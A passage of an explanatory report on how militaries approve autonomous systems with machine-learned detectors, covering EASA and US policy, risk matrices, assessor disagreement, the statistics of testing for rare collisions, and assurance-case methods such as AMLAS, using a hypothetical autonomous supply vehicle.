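5. They test the detector as part of the vehicle, and check the data and the learning process independently.

Engineers usually draw the development of conventional software as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version adds steps in the middle for data and training, so it looks like a W.

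The process lets a certifier trace failures back to the data requirements again. If the detector misses people who are lying down, a reviewer can check whether the requirements called for images of them. The process cannot show that the list of conditions was complete, and an enemy who learns that the detector looks for upright figures may crawl to avoid detection.

EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, for public consultation. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint standard on developing aircraft products that contain machine learning. The standard, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition concentrates on models that developers train before use and then freeze.

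None of this binds Europe's armed forces. EASA has no general authority over military aircraft, and the European Union's AI Act exempts AI used only for military purposes. National military authorities certify their own aircraft, often using European criteria derived from the American airworthiness handbook. An authority could fill the gap in those criteria by asking for learning-assurance evidence, some of which a manufacturer that sells to both civil and military markets would already have. The authority would still have to add what civil aviation leaves out, such as camouflage, jamming and deliberate attacks on the training data.

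NATO does not certify its members' systems either. It adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The Cove summarises them as calling for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. These terms are so general that an approval authority could hardly use them to reject a detector.

### The push for speed in Washington

American policy in 2026 has put much more weight on fielding systems quickly. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 set new timelines for AI development. It also changed what the department means by responsible AI, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports is now to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress and published its report on 14 October 2026.)

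This also gives suppliers less influence over how the military uses their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic had refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

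The June memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it does not abolish testing. The White House also called for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying it. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Under that definition, a supply vehicle approved only for dry ground would still need testing on wet ground.

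New organisations are also taking over parts of the approval chain. In November 2025 the department began replacing its programme executive officers, who accept Serious risks under the present rules, with portfolio acquisition executives who have wider powers. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems.

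On 30 September, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to deal with an acquisition system that cannot keep up with the technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to operate at a basic level by 1 October 2027. The planners intend to discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not legislate, the memo states, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Risk acceptance follows the acquisition chain, so a command with its own acquisition powers might also end up accepting the risks of the systems it wants to field.

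Two narrower changes concern particular products. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September, sets procedures for writing software with AI. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth reissued a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

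### Who is left to check

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether their testing was rigorous enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The department's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

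The office in charge of responsible AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for this work by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to settle problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI.

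Those three people were not supposed to check every system themselves. The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, and its military services and agencies carry out most of the policy. But their checks look uneven too. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. We can't tell from ten selected cases how common these problems are across all 378 uses.

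The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June 2026, would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them. According to the Arms Control Association, covered systems would have to let an operator intervene or shut them down, and record how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which programmes could use to estimate the risk from new detectors.

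The draft would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, in the same year that the department proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. It leaves some main terms vague. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not detail what human judgement over a weapon would look like.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on its own June draft and the version the House of Representatives passed in July. Negotiators can drop or rewrite provisions at this stage, so the June draft shows what the committee wanted but not necessarily what will become law.

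### Whether approval should be faster

Delay endangers lives as well as adding expense. If uncrewed vehicles could replace lorries on a road under attack, every extra month of testing keeps drivers on that road. Enemies also change their tactics quickly, so a perfectly tested system may arrive after they have learned to defeat it. Pressure for speed comes from Congress as well as the Pentagon's leadership. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies".

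Some approval delays come from paperwork, waiting for a board to meet, or repeating work that another programme has already done. An army could remove these delays without testing a detector any less.

The case against fielding systems quickly is strongest when the time is saved by testing less. Suppose the army could replace its crewed lorries with 1,000 autonomous supply vehicles, and that attacks would otherwise kill 20 drivers over the vehicles' lifetime. If the chance of a fatal collision is 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the vehicles will kill about five people, 15 fewer than the attacks would have, but if it is 10⁻⁴, they will kill about 50, which is 30 more. An official who skips the trials to save drivers' lives does not know which rate is correct.

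Fast approval can also slow adoption later, if soldiers stop using a system they do not trust or a serious accident grounds the whole fleet. The US Defense Department made a similar argument in 2022, presenting responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

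A limited early approval can reduce the conflict. The army could first use the supply vehicle on dry, fenced roads at low speed, with the radar guard working, and collect data on the detector there before extending the operating domain. Soldiers would get some of the benefit sooner, and few people would be exposed to the detector's mistakes. But somebody has to collect and study the data, and refuse the extension if the results are poor, which is difficult for a test office that has lost half its staff.

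## Why the risk figures rest on human judgement

People have to decide which results count as poor before they can use them as a reason not to extend the supply vehicle's operating domain. A risk assessment requires many such decisions. Someone has to think of each hazard, and engineers have to choose its severity and probability, after which anyone can read the risk level off the matrix.

### What the assessors have to decide

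The list of hazards depends on who draws it up. A team of brake engineers will probably list wet ground and worn pads, but may not think of a soldier asleep in a wheel rut. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, warns that such omissions affect full calculations as much as verbal ratings, because a missing factor is hard to notice.

People may not even agree on which systems need special attention. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that the Pentagon's AI centre once asked acquisition programmes that involved AI to identify themselves. None replied, although the centre had counted several hundred. Budgets or politics may have discouraged some programmes from answering, but people also disagree about what counts as AI.

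Severity is easier to judge when the vehicle hits someone at full speed, but harder when it has first braked on wet ground. If the detector picks up a person 20 metres ahead, the vehicle has 15 metres left when it starts to brake. Its speed when it reaches the person is √(10² − 2 × 3 × 15), which is about 3.2 m/s or 11 km/h. One engineer may expect bruises and a few days off work, which is Marginal. Another may picture the person falling under the wheels, which is Catastrophic. If the chance of this collision is one in 200 over the vehicle's life, the first judgement gives a Medium risk and the second a High one. The standard bases severity on what a mishap could result in, which supports the second judgement, but it does not define how unlikely an outcome must be before an assessor can ignore it.

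The software tables require a judgement about how much control the software has. A programme might argue that the radar guard is a redundant and independent safeguard, which would move the driving software from category 2 to category 3. That would change the index for a Catastrophic mishap from 1 to 2, and the programme would no longer have to analyse the detector's code. Engineers have to judge whether the guard is independent enough, because one splash of mud could block both the camera and the radar if they sit behind the same panel.

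Somebody also has to decide whether the tests resemble operations, as with the dummy and the soldier in wet camouflage. Every test programme leaves gaps. If nobody tested the vehicle in fog, the board can order more trials, ban driving in fog, or accept the risk because fog is rare where the vehicle will work. The board has to use its own judgement to choose between these options, because it has no test results for fog.

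### Sorting 4,641 concerns by hand

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) shows how laborious the first of these tasks can be. The three researchers, from the US Navy's federally funded research centre, CNA, set out to list the legal and ethical risks to consider before a military hands decisions to an autonomous system.

Their analysts read almost 200 documents, including targeting doctrine, papers on facial recognition and the literature of groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They extracted 4,641 items into a spreadsheet. To remove duplicates, they searched for key words, grouped the matches and decided case by case which items meant the same thing, a process they call "largely manual". They also deleted concerns that were unrelated to autonomy, that were neither legal nor ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or act on. This left 565 questions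 in 13 groups. One question is whether the system can recognise symbols such as a Red Cross.

Stumborg and colleagues chose not to rank the questions because a ranking would have been "unduly subjective". A question's importance depends on the mission, and the number of documents that mention it is a poor measure of that importance. For example, only two documents discussed whether a system could recognise an act of surrender, although this ability clearly matters in many battles.

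They then sent the list to experts around the department, whose comments sometimes conflicted. Some experts objected to a question because it went against their organisation's position. The researchers had no authority to settle these disputes and recommended that the department do so.

A programme manager who uses the list also has to discard the questions that do not apply and sort the rest into mandatory requirements and ones that would be nice to have. Stumborg and colleagues point out that this means tacitly accepting some risks, which then pass to the commanders who receive the system. The list makes it harder to forget a risk, but people must still decide how much each one matters. Even its main question on testing is only whether the tests reflect the operational environment "to the greatest extent practicable".

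### How far assessors differ

Relying so heavily on judgement would matter less if judgement were consistent. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested that consistency with 12 people who worked on car safety, eight of whom had taken part in international discussions of the industry's safety standard. In three groups of four, the participants rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The events were the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it should not.

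The car industry rates a hazard on its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily someone can avoid the harm, and combines these into one of five levels. The lowest, QM, needs only ordinary quality management, while levels A to D bring increasingly strict and expensive requirements. In one study, groups rated the same two events four times, and some members changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers handed out written rules, including a severity rating for each combination of obstacle, vehicle speed and obstacle speed.

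| Round | Written rules? | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

The rules helped less than the researchers had hoped. In the second round, two groups put hitting a pedestrian at level C, while the third decided it needed no special safety measures. All three groups finally agreed on the overall level for the braking event, but they still disagreed about its severity, so their agreement was partly luck. The researchers had not written rules for exposure because they thought the answer was obvious, but for the pedestrian event, the exposure ratings varied more than the other ratings.

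The groups explained that they had made different assumptions about the pod and its surroundings. Some also mentioned differences in training and national culture. There may be a commercial bias too, since a lower level makes a product cheaper to develop.

The experiment had only three groups, too few to estimate reliably how often assessors disagree. It also measured agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knew the right answer. But Khastgir and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found significant differences between teams in quantitative risk analysis as well. According to the review, making every team use the same method could bring their results closer together without making them correct.

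This is only indirect evidence about military boards. The participants were civilian engineers with 25 minutes per round, whereas a board has specialist advisers and a large file of test results. They also rated hazards instead of reviewing a finished safety argument. A direct test would give several boards the same file, have them work separately, and compare both the risk levels they assigned and the gaps they found in the argument. Without such results, nobody knows by how many risk levels boards typically differ.

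### How the matrix can put risks in the wrong order

Assessors who agree on every severity and probability can still get a misleading ranking. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a risk matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the US standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably qualify for the highest frequency rating. An ounce is a Negligible spill, so the first leak is rated a Medium risk, while ten pounds is Marginal or even Critical, so the second is rated High. But the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

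The current matrix allows similar errors. Suppose one fault in the supply vehicle has a two-in-a-million chance of starting a $10 million fire over the vehicle's life. Its severity is Catastrophic and its probability is Remote, so the risk is Serious and a programme executive officer must accept it. Another fault has a nine-in-1,000 chance of doing $90,000 of damage. Its severity is Negligible and its probability is Occasional, so the risk is Low and the programme manager can accept it. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $20 for the Serious risk and $810 for the Low one.

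Moving the boundaries between cells cannot remove every error, as the Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph of probability against loss, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a rarer mishap must cause a greater loss to be an equal risk. The cells' edges are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow the curve. Wherever the curve crosses an edge between two levels, some risks on the higher-rated side are smaller than some on the lower-rated side.

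Cox therefore proposed a weaker test, that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A matrix can pass only if no top cell shares an edge with a bottom cell. The current US matrix passes when judged by its example figures and its bands for financial loss, because the smallest expected loss at High is $10,000 and the largest at Low is just under $1,000. Its errors involve the two levels between High and Low, which also determine who signs.

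The categories are also very wide. If engineers cut the chance of a fatal collision 500-fold, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter, the risk is still Serious. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. When severe mishaps are mostly rare and mild ones common, as they are for many machines, a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random.

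An army may have good reasons to worry more about one $10 million fire than its expected loss suggests, especially if it cannot replace the vehicle. Cox recommended using risk matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper would replace them with calculations that use ranges and probability distributions. That would remove the ranking errors caused by the matrix cells, but the calculations would still need a probability of collision, which is the hardest figure to get for a learned detector.

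### How many trials a small probability needs

The most direct way to measure that probability is to run the vehicle and count collisions. Suppose the chance of a collision is p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through n encounters without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below p, the army needs so many encounters that a vehicle with a rate of p would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

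(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The army therefore needs roughly 3/p encounters.

| Collision rate to rule out, per encounter | Encounters needed with no collision | Driving hours at one encounter every ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 30,000 |
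| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 30 million |

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to cover 30 million hours. A single collision would raise the number of encounters required from 3 million to about 4.7 million. By the same rule, the 200 successful stops in the earlier example rule out only collision rates above about 1.5%. A vehicle with that rate would hit about seven people in its 500 encounters.

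The army could save time by staging the encounters. With one dummy trial a minute on each track, day and night, 3 million trials would take nearly six years on one track, or about seven months on ten. Simulation could be faster still, but either way somebody would have to judge how well the dummy or simulated figure represents a real person. Porter and colleagues warn that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly.

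The problem is much older than machine learning. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that people's lives depend on, such as aircraft controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. This software typically needed a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. If the probability were 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, testers would wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

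They also examined a possible shortcut, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers also could not reach the target by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. The reliability calculation for this method depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could confirm this at such low failure rates.

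Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. The supply vehicle has some of this advantage because it rarely meets people, but each encounter lasts several seconds and involves many images, and somebody has to check the result. The vehicle's target is also less extreme. One collision in a million encounters is 10⁻⁷ per driving hour, which is at the boundary of what Butler and Finelli called ultrareliability.

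Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, about what a reasonable person should believe after a long run without failures. In a simple version of the argument, an assessor starts with no opinion about p, so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n encounters without a collision, the probability that the next n will also pass without one is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about a half. If the supply vehicle completes its first 500 encounters safely, this assessor should give only about even odds that the next vehicle of the same type will do the same.

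An assessor who is more confident than that must have other reasons, such as a careful design process or a good record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini thought these reasons were legitimate but too weak to justify the most extreme claims. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that engineers can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

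Modest claims about reliability can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore adds that a programme that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing is also good at exposing a bad detector. If the supply vehicle would hit one person in 100, there is a 95% chance that it will hit at least one in 300 realistic trials.

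### When the conditions of use change

All these calculations assume that the tests come from the same mixture of situations as real use. Engineers call this mixture the operational profile. It matters for all software, but especially for a learned component. Porter and colleagues point out that testers cannot draw conclusions about untested scenarios if they do not understand how a system makes its decisions.

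In wartime the operational profile can change quickly. Suppose the supply vehicle hits one in a million of the standing people it encounters, but one in 100 of those who are crawling. Normally, only one encounter in 10,000 involves someone crawling. That proportion rises if the enemy starts shelling the road, because soldiers then spend much more time on the ground.

| Posture | Chance of a collision | Share of encounters before the shelling | Share of encounters during the shelling |
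|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% | 90% |
| Crawling | 10⁻² | 0.01% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of a collision** | | **2 × 10⁻⁶** | **10⁻³** |

The vehicle has become 500 times more dangerous, although its software has not changed. Over 500 encounters, the chance of at least one collision rises from about one in 1,000 to 39%. An earlier test report could be accurate and still give the board the wrong risk level.

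An enemy can also deliberately look for the detector's weaknesses. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly adversaries can find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can respond, instead of testing only against a fixed list of attacks. A board would learn more from these measurements than from a single failure rate, but someone would still have to estimate how capable and determined the real enemy will be.

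### Reliability models based on an operational profile

If engineers know the operational profile, they can combine it with detailed tests of the network. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) introduced a model for doing this. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed it further, with two co-authors from Britain's defence laboratory. The model has four steps:

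1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often real use will produce an input from each cell.
3. Test many slightly different inputs in each cell and count how often the network gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of real use, and add up the results.

The overall error rate is λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the share of use in cell i and λᵢ is the error rate there. The calculation for standing and crawling soldiers used this formula with only two cells. The full model also estimates the uncertainty in each figure and carries it through to the final result.

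Dong and colleagues first tried the model on an artificial task where a network classified points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. Its average error rate across all the cells was 0.30%, but this understated the risk. Weighting each cell by how often points fell in it raised the figure to 0.49%, because many were in the area where the network tended to make mistakes.

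The model can also reveal differences between networks that ordinary accuracy does not. The researchers trained one network normally on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and another on images altered to fool it. The second network got 16.3% of ordinary test images wrong, against 8.5% for the first, but the researchers estimated that it was more reliable because it coped better with small changes to an image. They also applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes, and to a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs.

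These gains depend on seven assumptions. The most important for a military system is that the data come from real use, an assumption the researchers admit "may not hold in practice". Developers usually collect a balanced set of examples so that the network learns every category, and they may not yet know the operational profile. The model also assumes that all inputs in a cell share one correct answer and are spread evenly within it, that engineers can estimate from the data how small the cells must be, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. For images, it assumes that most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of the cells.

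The remaining assumption is that the network does better than guessing everywhere, including in cells with no data. In the artificial task, the researchers relied on this to label those cells by a vote of the network's own predictions. If a detector consistently mistook crawling soldiers for rocks, the vote would label those cells "rock", and the estimate would include almost none of the errors. The version for images avoids the vote by testing only around images that engineers have already collected, so the estimate leaves out any kind of image that nobody collected.

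The model's margin of error does not include any of this doubt. For the artificial task, the estimate was 0.4891% and the upper confidence limit was 0.4899%. That narrow range covers the uncertainty in the calculation if the assumptions are true. A board still has to decide whether they are, and it needs a target to compare the result with. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues suggested matching the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but noted that a lack of data on that record could make this difficult.

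### Making the judgement better

No method removes judgement, but judgement can be improved. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW did this for its first car with Level 3 automation, which drives itself in limited conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Their framework combined designed experiments, road data and expert knowledge in a Bayesian analysis, a kind of statistics that starts with a stated belief and updates it as evidence arrives. The framework supported BMW's decision to release the system and the regulators' approval. The experts' opinions still affected the result, but in a Bayesian analysis a reviewer can see what the experts assumed, change it, and check how much the result changes.

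A military programme could use simpler versions of the same idea. It could ask each assessor for a range of probabilities, with reasons, before the group meets, so that the most senior person does not decide the rating by speaking first. It could also record each assessor's assumptions about speed, weather and people's behaviour, since differences in these led the car engineers to such different ratings. Khastgir and colleagues mention a proposal to have a second team check the first team's assumptions. They thought this would take too much time and too many people for the car industry, but it may be worthwhile for a weapon or a vehicle that an army will use for decades.

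Assessors can also practise making well-calibrated predictions, so that events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. One-in-a-million collisions are too rare to practise on, but assessors can predict something more frequent, such as how many people the detector will miss in its next 1,000 encounters in rain. An assessor who predicts this well could still be wrong about the rarest events, but bad predictions would be a reason to trust the assessor less.

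Porter and colleagues suggest a way to get this kind of feedback from systems that are difficult to certify. They compare it to the training of junior doctors, who begin with the safest tasks under supervision. The army would start with the least risky use, as with a limited approval for fenced roads, but the vehicle would also record what it would have done if allowed to do more. For example, the detector could run without controlling the brakes while a soldier drove. Each time the soldier braked for someone the detector had missed, the assessors would learn something about their estimate without anyone being hurt.

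## How an assurance case argues that a system is safe

In an assurance case, engineers write down their judgements alongside the conclusions that depend on them, so a reviewer can challenge each judgement separately. A reviewer who sees only a risk level cannot tell which judgements produced it or which of them were doubtful.

### Claims, reasoning and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the supply vehicle is safe enough to use on this road". The top claim, which is the one the approval authority cares about, is usually too broad to test, so engineers keep dividing it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test report, calculation or inspection record to support it directly. They must also explain at each step why the sub-claims, if true, would be enough to support the broader claim.

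Context defines what a claim covers, including the software version and the operating domain. Assumptions are claims that the engineers accept without support.

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Researchers at the University of York and the British consultancy Adelard developed its two common notations in the 1990s. In York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a goal, the reasoning is a strategy and the evidence is a solution. Engineers draw these as boxes joined by arrows and attach the context, assumptions and justifications at the side. Adelard's notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has only the three elements in its name, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

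Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of Adelard, use a stricter form of CAE that allows only five kinds of step. For the supply vehicle, they might look like this:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "Rarely hits people" becomes "hits at most one person in a million encounters".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, for example one for daylight and one for darkness.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent, such as a prototype with the same brakes.
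- **Calculation or proof** derives a result, such as the 15-metre stopping distance on dry ground.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a document that supports it directly, such as a brake-test report.

Each step in the argument can have a side claim that explains why the step is valid. If the engineers tested a prototype, the side claim might be that the production vehicle weighs no more than the prototype. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but a real case would need them.

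### A small case for the supply vehicle

Suppose the top claim is that the vehicle kills at most one person per million encounters, which would make the risk Serious. The context is a dry, fenced road in daylight, a speed of 10 m/s and one frozen version of the detector. The engineers assume that somebody stops the vehicle when it rains, and that nobody steps out from cover less than 15 metres ahead.

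| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The vehicle stops in time if the detector or the radar guard picks up a person at least 15 metres ahead | Stopping-distance calculation and brake tests with a full load |
| The detector misses at most one person in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
| The radar guard misses at most one person in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters with the camera off, without a miss |
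| The guard is just as likely to pick up the people the detector misses as anyone else | Design review showing separate sensors, mountings and power supplies |

The vehicle hits someone only if the detector and the guard both miss them, so the chance is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. (A real case would also need a branch for brake failure, which would use up part of that allowance.)

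The last row is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose one in 100 of the people the detector misses is lying in a rut deep enough to hide them from the radar too. The guard then misses about 1.1% of the people the detector has missed, and the chance of a collision rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Over 500 encounters that is about one in 180, which makes the risk High, so the decision goes to the component acquisition executive. A review of mountings and power supplies would not reveal this problem.

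Testing the last row directly would require about 3,000 people whom the detector had missed. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, the army would need 3 million encounters to find them, as many as it would need without the assurance argument. The argument reduces the testing from 3 million encounters to 6,000 only if the two systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to combining several versions of a program by vote.

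Engineers can still look for counterexamples cheaply. They could put dummies in ruts, under tarpaulins and behind wire, and check whether the guard misses the same ones as the detector. A few shared misses would disprove the claim, although finding none would not prove it.

### Building the argument for a learned component

The claim about the detector needs more support than a count of trials, because the trials cover only the conditions that somebody thought to stage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a York method for this part of the case, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages has a standard argument that engineers fill in with the details of their component.

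| Stage | What it takes in | What it adds to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system's safety requirements, design and environment | A claim that the component meets its share of the requirements in that environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's share of the requirements | Measurable targets for the model, with reasons to think they match the original requirements |
| 3. Data | The model's targets | A claim that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
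| 4. Learning | The targets, development data and internal test data | A log of the developers' choices, and results from their own tests |
| 5. Verification | The finished model and data its developers have not used | Independent test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model, its hardware and the assumptions about its use | Results from tests on the real hardware, and a plan for monitoring |

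Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that has to recognise stop signs. In the first stage, the engineers work out that the detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second stage turns these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and position errors. The model must reach that score in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.

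These conversions need careful checking. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it by detecting 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth, and the car would drive straight past that sign.

The problems at the data stage are more ordinary. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones. A reviewer should ask whether the artificial rain looks enough like real rain.

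For verification, the team adds more fog to the images until the model's score falls below 0.90, then argues that fog on the car's routes will normally be thinner than that. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification on that computer to check that the model still performs well enough.

The method assumes that earlier safety analysis gave the component the right requirements. A hazard that nobody listed, such as the soldier asleep in a wheel rut, could therefore go unnoticed through all six stages. When a team applied AMLAS to software for diagnosing prostate cancer, for example, deployment revealed that the software could detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified.

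Other teams have used the method for wildfire alerts, emergency braking and advice on treating sepsis. These uses suggest that engineers can follow it in different fields, but they don't show whether the resulting systems are safer. Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics for a model.

AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative models are harder to cover because developers discover many of their capabilities only after training. A supplier may also change such a model without telling the organisation that relies on it.

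### Templates for British defence

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover more of the system than AMLAS does. Their two example systems are a surveillance drone and an autonomous vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, much like the supply vehicle.

The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which in British defence means that the duty holders can sign for it. Three claims support this top claim: the requirements capture all the behaviour that safety depends on, the system meets them when it enters service, and it will continue to meet them. Separate templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes.

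Engineers using the requirements template have to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. "Avoid people" is not well-defined, and a list that mentions only standing people is incomplete. The supply vehicle's 22-metre stopping requirement is well-defined but invalid, because it exceeds the detector's range. Bloomfield and colleagues add that conventional parts may have to make up for weaknesses in machine-learned ones. The radar guard might therefore need stricter requirements than it would on a lorry with a driver.

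Engineers must also show that their evidence is trustworthy. A trial report may need a second document to show that the testers were competent and recorded every failure. Someone could then ask for evidence about that document too. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this "could get horribly recursive", so in practice a reviewer has to decide when to stop asking.

The templates list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. Some of these came from two workshops with defence officials and outside experts. The team had not yet applied the templates to a particular vehicle when the final version appeared in February 2021. The templates do not cover the ethics of autonomous weapons or much of the human operator's role.

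### Arguing from three properties

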